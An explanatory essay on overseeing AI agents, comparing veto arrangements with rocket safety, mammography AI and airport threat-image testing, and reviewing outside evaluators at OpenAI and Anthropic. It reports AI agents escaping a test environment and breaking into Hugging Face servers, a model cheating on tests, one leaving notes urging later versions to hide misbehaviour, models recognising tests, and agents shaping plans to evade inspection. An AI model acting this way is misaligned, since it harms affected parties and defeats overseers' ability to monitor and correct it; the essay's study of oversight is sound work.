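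Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the number of interval cancers fell by only 11. The rest might have shown up at a later screening, and a few might never have harmed anyone. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, which doctors generally want to find early, and the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade early cancers than the other group. Only longer follow-up can show how much the women benefited.

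The trial also changed two things at once. The AI removed the second reader from most scans and gave the remaining reader a risk score and sometimes marks on the image. This extra help may have hidden a loss from removing the second reader. ScreenTrustCAD, another prospective trial, provides more direct evidence, since its AI replaced one of the two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that cancer detection was at least roughly as good as with two radiologists, with a ratio of 1.04 (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09).

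The radiologists in MASAI often overruled the software. It flagged about 1% of scans as extra high risk, with an instruction to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but radiologists recalled only 39% of them, which kept false alarms low. Most of these radiologists were experienced, though, and Lång and colleagues warn that people may come to rely too much on the AI once studies have shown that it is safe. If radiologists also lose some skill, as doctors performing colonoscopies may have, a trial lasting under two years might not detect it.

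### Whether an AI agent meets the same conditions

All three changes involved a narrow task and left people in charge of the rules. A general-purpose AI agent compares poorly on both, and its mistakes can be harder to detect:

| | Stray rockets | Collision warnings | Breast scans | General-purpose AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the machine decides** | Whether one flight has broken its limits | Whether to climb or descend | Whether a scan needs a second reader | How to do almost any task on a computer |
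| **How people learn of a mistake** | They see where the rocket went | A collision or near-collision | A later diagnosis | A failure, a complaint, or possibly never |
| **Evidence for the change** | Tests, simulated failures and shadow flights | Two accidents or near-accidents, and a strong argument for one authority | A randomised trial with 105,934 women | Depends on the agent and the task |
| **What people still control** | The rules and the decision to launch | The flying, and the controller's authority at other times | The decision to recall a woman | Permissions, if the agent can't change them |

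The best argument for relaxing the veto is that the human overseer may be worse than the machine. Anthropic's paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than its automatic check did. Even two radiologists missed some cancers, and Swedish clinics adopted AI without waiting for it to be perfect. A company that waits for a flawless checker before relaxing the veto could let more harm through in the meantime.

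The company can also make the task narrower. Suppose 50 of the 200 daily requests are deletions of temporary files from a test database. With the same costs and catch rate as before, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 0.75% of these requests are harmful. If the overseer checks 400 of them and finds that all are harmless, the company can be 95% confident that the true share is below that level, because:

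(1 − 0.0075)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

That takes eight working days. But suppose the deletions affect customer records and a harmful one loses the company 100,000 minutes instead of 1,000. The break-even share is then 0.0075%, and the company would need about 40,000 harmless deletions in a row. At 50 a day this takes more than three years, by which time the company will probably have replaced the agent several times. A good record can therefore justify dropping the veto fairly quickly where mistakes are minor, but only very slowly where they could be disastrous.

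The calculation also favours the agent because it assumes that someone notices every harmful deletion, that future requests resemble past ones, and that mistakes are independent. An agent that made no mistakes with temporary files for eight days may still misread an unusual instruction on the ninth. Hostile text can also change what an agent tries to do, whereas a tumour doesn't change its appearance to fool a particular piece of software.

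A separate checker avoids some of these problems. The MASAI researchers planned to store their mammograms to test new versions of the AI on scans with known outcomes. A company could similarly keep a large set of past requests, label the harmful ones and test each new version of its checker on the set before using that version. This works because the checker's answer doesn't change the stored request. It works less well for the agent itself, because each of its actions affects what it sees and does next.

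The independence of whoever judges the evidence also matters. The government owned the rocket safety software and approved its rules, but it also wanted cheaper launches. Public bodies and a cancer charity paid for MASAI, but one of its researchers headed a Norwegian screening programme that had a research agreement with the AI's maker. Anthropic, by contrast, tested its own automatic check before making it the default. An outside group could repeat that test fairly easily, and a company that depends on the result should want it repeated.

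So the evidence could support replacing the overseer's veto over temporary files with a separate checker, but it doesn't support removing the veto over customer records. MASAI similarly dropped the second reader only for scans with lower scores. The company should also adopt a stopping rule like the trial's. For example, it could require the agent to ask for approval again if staff have to restore deleted files twice in one month.

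## What overseers inside AI companies are allowed to do

The managers of the software company can choose whether a person or an automatic checker approves their agent's deletions. But they have no say in how the AI company trained the agent or whether it was safe enough to sell. An overseer inside the AI company might have a say in those decisions. Their authority could cover an agent's actions, such as a command it tries to run on the AI company's servers, or the company's decisions to train a model, use it internally or release it.

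In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Somebody with the power to halt the agents might have ended the attack early, but a committee that could only block public releases could not have, because OpenAI was running the agents in its own tests.

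### Who can hold back a model

The people with the most formal power over these decisions run the companies or sit on their boards. In 2024, OpenAI gave its board's Safety and Security Committee the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, which is close to a veto. But the company's leaders brief the committee on safety tests, so its real authority depends on what they tell it.

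OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 because it considered the model unreliable and found that it frequently ignored instructions, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. This is good evidence that the company will give up a product launch over some safety problems, but weaker evidence of what would happen if the committee objected to a release that the managers wanted.

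Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is defensible because a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival overtake it. But a pledge to pause is most needed when companies are competing, and Anthropic could remove this one by rewriting its own policy.

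The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, holds that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes and corporate governance but don't replace them. Under that arrangement, the company still decides whether to release a model, though outsiders may inform the decision.

### Testing a model from outside

METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and investigates how they might cause harm. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI gave METR remote access to the finished model, another version METR calls "railfree", and the model's unedited chain of thought. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire about risks.

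METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and had no veto over OpenAI's model. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary before publication. OpenAI evidently didn't block every unflattering result, since METR reported that it had caught the model cheating on its tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. But readers can't tell from this what OpenAI would have refused to approve.

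Overseers can get better terms. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that when METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

Outside testers often have very little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before the release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit the time it had. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another organisation that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

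Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, blames this on the companies having "all the bargaining power". An evaluator who rejects the terms gets no access, and the company can look for someone less demanding. Money can't entirely solve this. METR reported in August 2026 that it had secured about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, so it could probably survive financially if an AI company stopped cooperating. But it would still lose access to unreleased models.

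METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies, although it otherwise takes no payment from them or their employees. It also shares a building with some AI company staff, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such staff. Its position resembles that of a resident inspector who lives near the plant, but inspectors are moved elsewhere after a few years and METR's evaluators are not.

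A stricter rule against such ties would exclude many of the people who understand the systems best. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that experts will probably have crossed paths professionally with the people they assess.

### Three weeks inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from each of two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, worked inside OpenAI to test the system it uses to monitor its own agents. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the researchers could examine internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building.

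The two researchers were therefore checking the company's overseers and had no authority over the agents. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI later told them that it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified this. The visit may well have improved the monitoring without giving the researchers any power to demand changes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

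Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed public list of weaknesses in a monitoring system could help an attacker or even an AI agent. Companies also worry that an evaluator could take their secrets to a rival, or lose them. METR had two security incidents in 2026, although it believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either. Hiding the fact that something was redacted is harder to justify. Readers who know that OpenAI has removed a paragraph can treat the remaining conclusions with more caution, and OpenAI can usually disclose a redaction without revealing what it removed.

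At around the same time, OpenAI let METR staff and a Redwood employee work from its offices for six days to study how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face attack. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that METR based its published report on the material it could access. The visitors were investigating after the event, so nobody expected them to stop anything.

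### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said his company would let outside evaluators such as METR verify that it was keeping its safety commitments and assess its models' alignment, meaning how well they did what their developers intended. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised on 12 September to match this. He said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

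Six days later more than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter about what such access should involve. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

- **Independence:** The AI company shouldn't own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on the findings.
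- **Different views:** The company should use several evaluators with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
- **Transparency:** Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company may redact only certain kinds of sensitive information, and only within a limited time.
- **Protection:** The company shouldn't punish evaluators for unwelcome conclusions, and their funding should be secure enough to survive a dispute.
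- **Access:** Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior staff who do comparable work, including private conversations with relevant employees.

None of these conditions lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release. The most useful substitute is the transparency condition's requirement for prompt, unfiltered communication with the company's board. An evaluator at OpenAI could then take a serious finding straight to the committee that can delay a release, without first persuading the managers who want to sell the model.

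On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR, they pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The agreement is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It gives nobody outside a company the legal power to intervene if the company chooses a friendly auditor, narrows the scope of the audit or ignores its findings.

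### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic says the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe training, speak to staff and examine how it builds and releases models. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

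The main objection is that Accenture already does business with Anthropic. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group to encourage other firms to adopt Anthropic's products. This seems to conflict with the Evaluator Forum's independence condition, unless the joint group counts as insignificant. If Faculty published a finding that Anthropic's monitoring is poor, another part of Accenture might have a harder time selling Claude to banks. Faculty's staff could recognize that risk without any threat from Anthropic.

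Accenture does have the advantage of being a large organisation with many technical staff, which small nonprofits can't easily match. Anthropic also acknowledges that standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding remain unsettled, and it has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. But Anthropic, like the factories that hired their own pollution auditors, chose its assessor and could punish it for an unwelcome finding, in this case by ending either relationship.

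### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI told AFP that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, and that some of this involved an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. OpenAI didn't publicly explain what else had happened.

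The researchers gave a very different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its commercial interests. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, and gave him no further details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

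Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right, and parts of both could be true. An employee might break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator do a better job. OpenAI may also have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the information it wants to protect.

Even if OpenAI was entirely justified, an engineer who saw three colleagues lose their jobs may hesitate before telling an evaluator about a worrying training run. The dismissed researchers feared that the company's statements had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. The Evaluator Forum's conditions protect evaluators from retaliation but don't mention the employees who speak to them. That is a serious gap, because much of the on-site overseer's advantage comes from conversations like the engineer's complaint about the broken backup. An evaluator who works inside the building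 can still learn little if employees are afraid to talk.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that this work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord. Each organisation has its own task:

- **Apollo Research**, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will look for signs that models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions.
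- **METR** will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful actions. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research group, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire**, which develops tools for examining the inside of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training.

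Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Help with training may be valuable, but an assessor that reports mainly to the company's own researchers isn't a substitute for one that reports to the public.

Apollo has published the most detailed terms. Its team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their safeguards, that demanding tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

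Answering these questions requires more than access to a finished model. Apollo Research has argued that testing only the final version won't be enough to assess scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims from its developers. A model may behave well in such a test because it recognises the test. Records from training can show what OpenAI rewarded, when a worrying behaviour first appeared and how staff responded. By OpenAI's own account, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol left notes during training that advised later versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users (UA.News, *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*).

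Apollo will receive relevant code, training data, and records of what the model did and what rewards it got, and will have access to intermediate versions. But the arrangement covers only the agreed claims and particular models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material if providing it is technically impractical, creates a security risk or would reveal intellectual property, but it has promised not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable.

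This promise is useful but hard to check. A record showing that OpenAI ignored a warning might also reveal how it trains its models. If OpenAI withheld the record to protect its intellectual property, Apollo might not be able to tell whether it also wanted to avoid embarrassment.

The limits on staff contact differ most clearly from the September promise. Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* explains that if any other employee brings it relevant confidential information, Apollo must stop the conversation and go through OpenAI. The employee could then raise the problem only with the company's knowledge, so one who distrusts the managers may keep quiet.

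Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In the software company, this would be like letting the overseer see the database but not attend the morning meeting or read the engineers' chat.

Apollo also can't freely publish what employees tell it. Suppose an authorised engineer says that a training run rewarded a model for concealing mistakes. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it, or if Apollo can verify it independently, for example from the training records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

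OpenAI may similarly ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its two public reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This improves on the summer pilot, in which the evaluators couldn't independently reveal what OpenAI had removed, but readers may still have to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. Apollo objected to this and argued that evaluators should be able to share their results with a suitable outside audience even when the developer tries to prevent it.

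The new arrangement is also much larger. If all six members work full-time for four months, at about 21 working days a month, they will spend roughly 500 working days on the assessment, compared with about 32 in total for the two researchers in the summer pilot. However, four months is short compared with the years a resident nuclear inspector spends at a plant, and OpenAI will keep training models after the team leaves.

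Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI wanted to retreat from it quietly. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but doesn't think they meet that promise. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't yet on the approved list and have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

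Korbak and Mowshowitz are right about the gap, since an employee who needed permission to speak to most colleagues and couldn't read their messages would have trouble doing the job. But Apollo can publish its own conclusions about the company, which employees normally can't do, so OpenAI has a legitimate reason to be more careful with an assessor than with a new recruit. OpenAI could allow wider conversations and use the existing attestation rule to control only what Apollo publishes from them.

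### Whether evaluators should have a veto

The companies' and evaluators' descriptions of these arrangements give outsiders the power to examine and report, but no power to stop a training run or a release:

| Overseer | Who chooses or pays them | What they can see | What they can publish | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's board | Briefings from the company's leaders | It mainly advises and decides internally | It can delay a release |
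| METR, testing GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI grants access; METR takes no fee | The model, its reasoning and written answers | A summary that OpenAI approves | Nothing |
| METR and Redwood's summer pilot | OpenAI grants access; METR takes no fee | Internal code, documents and some staff | A broad summary, with redactions by OpenAI | Nothing |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic chooses and pays | Access comparable to an employee's | Reporting standards are still unsettled | No announced power |
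| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI chooses | Agreed records, models and staff | Two reports, with some evidence redacted | No announced power |

If an evaluator had a veto, an evaluation that took too long would delay the company's release. Without one, SecureBio had four days to test Astra, and when the time ran out, OpenAI could release the model anyway. If the release needed SecureBio's consent, as a flight needs the dispatcher's, OpenAI would have a strong reason to provide the model earlier and answer questions quickly. A veto would also let an evaluator stop a release if it found a serious danger and the managers disagreed. At present the evaluator can write a critical report, but the company may already have released the model by the time anyone reads it.

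A company that has to give evaluators a veto may choose less demanding ones or tell them less. Aghion and Tirole's result on communication applies quite well here, because OpenAI can decide which records and employees its evaluators see. Its engineers might discuss an ambiguous training result with an evaluator who can only write about it, but consult lawyers first if the evaluator could cancel the launch. Publication creates some of the same fear, so removing the veto doesn't guarantee openness.

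An evaluator with a veto might also become less willing to criticise a model it had approved. If Apollo signed off on a release and the model later caused harm, Apollo would have a reputation to protect when it investigated. The Red Army's commissars of 1941 had a similar problem once they shared responsibility for the battle. METR can currently investigate an OpenAI incident without having approved the agents involved.

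The limits of current evaluations are another reason for caution. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether test results apply outside the test's specific settings. METR's measurement of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that people are losing the ability to test how models behave when the models think nobody is watching.

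Suppose 1 in every 20 models is too dangerous to release, and an evaluator's tests flag half of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 20 models, the evaluator would block an average of 0.5 dangerous ones and 1.9 safe ones, so about four in five blocked models would be safe. This could still be worthwhile if a dangerous release would be disastrous, but the company would be under great pressure to overrule the evaluator. The evaluator's approval could also make the dangerous models that the tests missed look safer than they were.

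Unlike resident nuclear inspectors, embedded evaluators have no regulator to enforce their findings. NPR reports that no law requires AI companies to submit to third-party evaluations, and that the EU's AI Act only recommends them to large developers. Kokotajlo wants laws that require the evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

Publication can still bring in people with more power. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack, which METR and Redwood had investigated, as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". But a lawsuit is a slow way to stop an agent that is already causing harm.

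A power to delay a release for a short time might work better than a full veto. An evaluator who found a serious problem could hold back a release for two weeks, during which the board would have to read the finding and answer it in writing. The board would then decide whether to release the model. With the figures above, this would add about five weeks of delay over 20 releases, and a mistaken objection wouldn't keep a safe model off the market for long. The same rule could apply to a new internal use of a model, but stopping agents already attacking another company's servers would require someone on duty who could act immediately.

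A company could offer such a delay voluntarily, but it could withdraw the offer when a competitor was about to launch a better model. A fixed-term contract would make withdrawing harder, as the Thor agreement did for five years, and a law would make it harder still.

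## How to test whether a veto still works

An overseer can keep a formal veto long after they stop using it properly, and the number of refusals is a poor guide to whether they still use it well. Suppose three overseers, Ann, Ben and Cara, each receive 200 requests a day. Ann reads them all and refuses the 2 harmful ones. Ben approves by reflex, but refuses 2 harmless commands because they contain the word "delete". Cara's engineers know that she refuses any deletion without a backup and any copying of private data, so they correct both problems before the requests reach her, and she has nothing to refuse.

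| | Harmful actions first planned | Harmful requests received | Harmful requests refused | Harmful actions that run | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 99% |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 99% |
| Cara | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A manager who looked only at approval rates would see no difference between Ann and Ben, and would worry most about Cara, even though her veto prevents as much harm as Ann's. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called Cara's kind of influence the rule of anticipated reactions, in which people adjust their proposals to what they expect a powerful person to accept, so that person can have influence without using their power. A US president who vetoes nothing may still shape the law if Congress drops clauses it expects him to refuse.

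An overseer who reads nothing can also use the rule as an excuse by claiming to be a deterrent. To check Cara's claim, the company could ask the engineers what they changed before submitting a request. It could also let the agents work on a copy of the database without an approval step. If they delete records there without a backup, but never ask Cara to approve such a deletion in the real database, her veto probably makes a difference.

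An agent might also adjust to what the overseer would notice, which is much worse than adjusting to what they would refuse. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent that could predict what a person is unlikely to inspect could choose its plans, explanations or timing to hide a problem. Cara's approval rate would be 100% in that case too.

### Planting known faults

A seeded test avoids much of this uncertainty because the company knows in advance which requests the overseer should refuse. Anthropic used one to compare its paid testers with an automatic check, and airports use a similar method continuously to monitor individual employees.

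The airport system is called threat image projection. While a screener examines X-ray images of passengers' bags, software adds a prerecorded picture of a gun, knife or bomb to between 1% and 4% of the images. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately reveals whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added picture. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold.

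Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, checked whether these scores predict how well screeners catch real prohibited items. They analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, along with nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners caught 79% of these items, and those who found more of the fake images caught more of the real ones. As a rough guide, if one screener catches 79% of the real items, a colleague who scores one standard deviation higher on the fakes would catch about 85%.

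However, screeners found a larger share of the fake images than of the real items. Buser and colleagues therefore warn against expecting someone who scores 90% on the fake images to find 90% of actual threats. The score is more useful for comparing screeners, or for noticing that one has become worse.

In the software company, the overseer now receives 50 requests a day. Suppose the company adds one harmful request each day for 60 working days, or about three months, and the overseer refuses 45 of them. The catch rate is 75%, but 60 tests leave a lot of room for luck. For a share p measured in n tests, Wilson's formula, a standard method, gives this 95% interval:

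(p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)) ÷ (1 + 3.84/n)

If an overseer vetoes 45 of 60 planted harmful requests, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 63% to 84%. The overseer might therefore miss as few as one harmful request in six or more than one in three. Narrowing the interval to about 5 percentage points either side would take nearly 300 planted requests, or more than a year at one per working day. The company may have replaced the agent by then.

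Airports have the same difficulty. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener were enough for a rough comparison between groups, as long as the average score stayed below 90%. They recommend a more reliable score before an employer acts against an individual, and reaching that reliability took between 159 and 324 images, depending on the period. The number rose over the four years because scores improved, which made good and very good screeners harder to tell apart. Scores may have improved because the screeners became more skilled or because they came to recognise the images.

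The company also has to count how many harmless requests the overseer refuses, since somebody who refused everything would catch all 60 planted requests. If the overseer approves a planted deletion, the software must discard it instead of running it.

### When the overseer can recognise the test

Planted faults sometimes look artificial. At an airport, for example, the software may add an image of a bomb at an odd angle to an X-ray of a tray where the laptop, watch and belt all lie flat. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 professional screeners on 600 images from an airport and found that poor alignment made threats easier to spot.

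This fault had a small overall effect because it affected only about one image in six. (Buser and colleagues, citing the same earlier research, report that about a third of images looked unrealistic.) Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that without misaligned threats, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of the images instead of 11.7%. A less obvious problem distorted the scores much more. The software often put threats in nearly empty bags or trays, while a real attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag. When the researchers left out the simplest bags, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points.

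The software company could make both mistakes. It might plant a command naming a table that doesn't exist, which the overseer would soon learn to spot. Or it might plant a blatant order to erase everything, when the real danger is a routine clean-up aimed at the wrong database. The overseer would then score very well and might start looking for signs of a test instead of signs of harm.

An overseer who works among the engineers can also recognise a test by asking the engineer what the command is for. If the engineer has never heard of it, the overseer will guess that it is a test. To prevent this, the company could tell the engineer about the test and base the planted request on the team's current work, perhaps by changing one detail of a request that an agent made last month. It should also tell overseers that tests happen, without saying when. The airport's screeners, for example, knew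 that the system was monitoring them.

Even a realistic planted command doesn't test for capture, because refusing it disappoints nobody. An overseer might catch every planted deletion and still approve a doubtful one for a friend with a deadline. Airports use real people as well as fake images in their covert tests, and a company could do something similar. A manager could ask an engineer to press the overseer to approve a request that the overseer ought to refuse. The company should do this rarely, because overseers who suspect every colleague of acting will stop hearing about problems such as broken backups in casual conversation.

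### Signs in the ordinary record

Planted requests are a small part of the overseer's work, and the company's software already records the rest. Mitchell and colleagues propose several warning signs to look for, but all of them can mislead:

| Sign | Possible warning | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or complex requests take no longer than simple ones | Experience makes people faster, and a request left open during a coffee break looks like a careful review |
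| Disagreement | The overseer refuses less often as the months pass or as the work gets more complex | The agent may have improved |
| Questions | The overseer doesn't ask for more information when the stakes are higher | The approval screen may already show it |
| Agent's style | Requests become more confident or easier to skim as the overseer tires | The company may have installed a new version, or the afternoon's tasks may differ |
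| Audit | Another reviewer disagrees with the overseer's past decisions | Careful people disagree about risk |

Mitchell and colleagues admit that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people are rewarded for it. An overseer whose pay depends on review time can leave each request open longer.

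When an overseer starts refusing fewer requests, planting faulty ones can help show why. If the overseer still catches the same share of equally difficult planted requests, the agent has probably improved. If that share has also fallen, the overseer has probably become less careful.

Auditors and overseers may disagree more than managers expect. In Turan's study, three simulated reviewers judged a set of actions that included many difficult cases. Their agreement was only 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Their majority verdict matched Turan's own label for only 74% of the actions. Human reviewers might agree more, but an auditor who disputes a quarter of an overseer's decisions on cases like these hasn't shown that the overseer was careless.

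### What happens after a refusal

Another test is to trace what happened after each refusal. The company should first check the database to see whether the refused action happened in some other form.

Another way to test a veto is to look at appeals. Suppose the overseer refuses 40 requests in three months, the engineers appeal against 10 of the refusals, and management reverses 8. The other 32 refusals still stood, and the engineers naturally appealed against those they thought weakest, so the 80% success rate on appeal is less worrying than it sounds. The managers may also have reversed refusals because they were impatient for a release. A reviewer who doesn't know who won each appeal, and doesn't work for those managers, could judge whether the refusals were reasonable.

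A record without reversals can also be misleading. Management may have upheld every refusal because the overseer refuses only trivial things, or only what the managers already dislike. The most informative refusals are those that set the company back, such as by delaying a release. If management upheld one of these, the engineers have a reason to take the next refusal seriously. There may be only one or two a year, so reading them closely makes more sense than calculating a percentage.

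### Making harmful requests seem less rare

If the tests show that an overseer has become inattentive, planted faults may also help restore their attention. People tend to miss things that rarely appear, so researchers have tried making them appear more often.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a 2007 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues asked participants to judge 1,000 simulated X-rays of luggage, 2% of which contained a target. The researchers also inserted ten bursts of 40 images, half of them with targets, and told participants after each image in a burst whether they had been right. With the bursts, participants missed rare targets at no higher a rate than common ones. However, they also raised more false alarms, and the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images. Similar bursts later made professional baggage screeners and specialists who look for cervical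 cancer more willing to report a target and better at telling targets from harmless images.

At the software company, a burst of 40 requests would take the overseer 4 hours at 6 minutes each, and the benefit might be gone by the next day.

Scattering the extra cases through the ordinary work may be more practical. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. The researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either together in the middle or scattered throughout, and both methods improved detection about equally. In a later experiment with 81 students and two possible targets, scattered displays raised the share of rare targets found from 68.7% to 74.4%, with hardly any false alarms. The extra displays helped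 even without feedback, apparently because people came to expect more targets.

But when every planted target was of one kind, the students became no better at finding the other kind. A company that planted only careless deletions might therefore leave its overseer just as likely to miss an attempt to publish private data. Becker and colleagues think that varied examples from a broad category, such as weapons, might help with the whole category, but they haven't tested this.

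*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested having two people read each image against having one person read it with many planted targets mixed in, which kept the workload the same. The planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of the two experiments, the single reader found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and the researchers advised against trying the method in a clinic.

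Extra false alarms are less of a problem for the software company. If a wrongly refused request wastes 20 minutes and a harmful action wastes 1,000, the company can accept up to 50 extra false alarms for each additional harmful request the overseer catches.

A review of earlier experiments also suggests that people who miss rare targets are often too ready to answer "nothing there". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (g = −1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't clearly change (g = 0.13). The true shift in reluctance may be smaller than this estimate, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

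Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in experiments that gave feedback after every case. When almost every case is harmless, people who get constant feedback are repeatedly reminded of that. The company should therefore give prompt feedback on planted faults but probably not tell the overseer each time that a harmless approval was correct.

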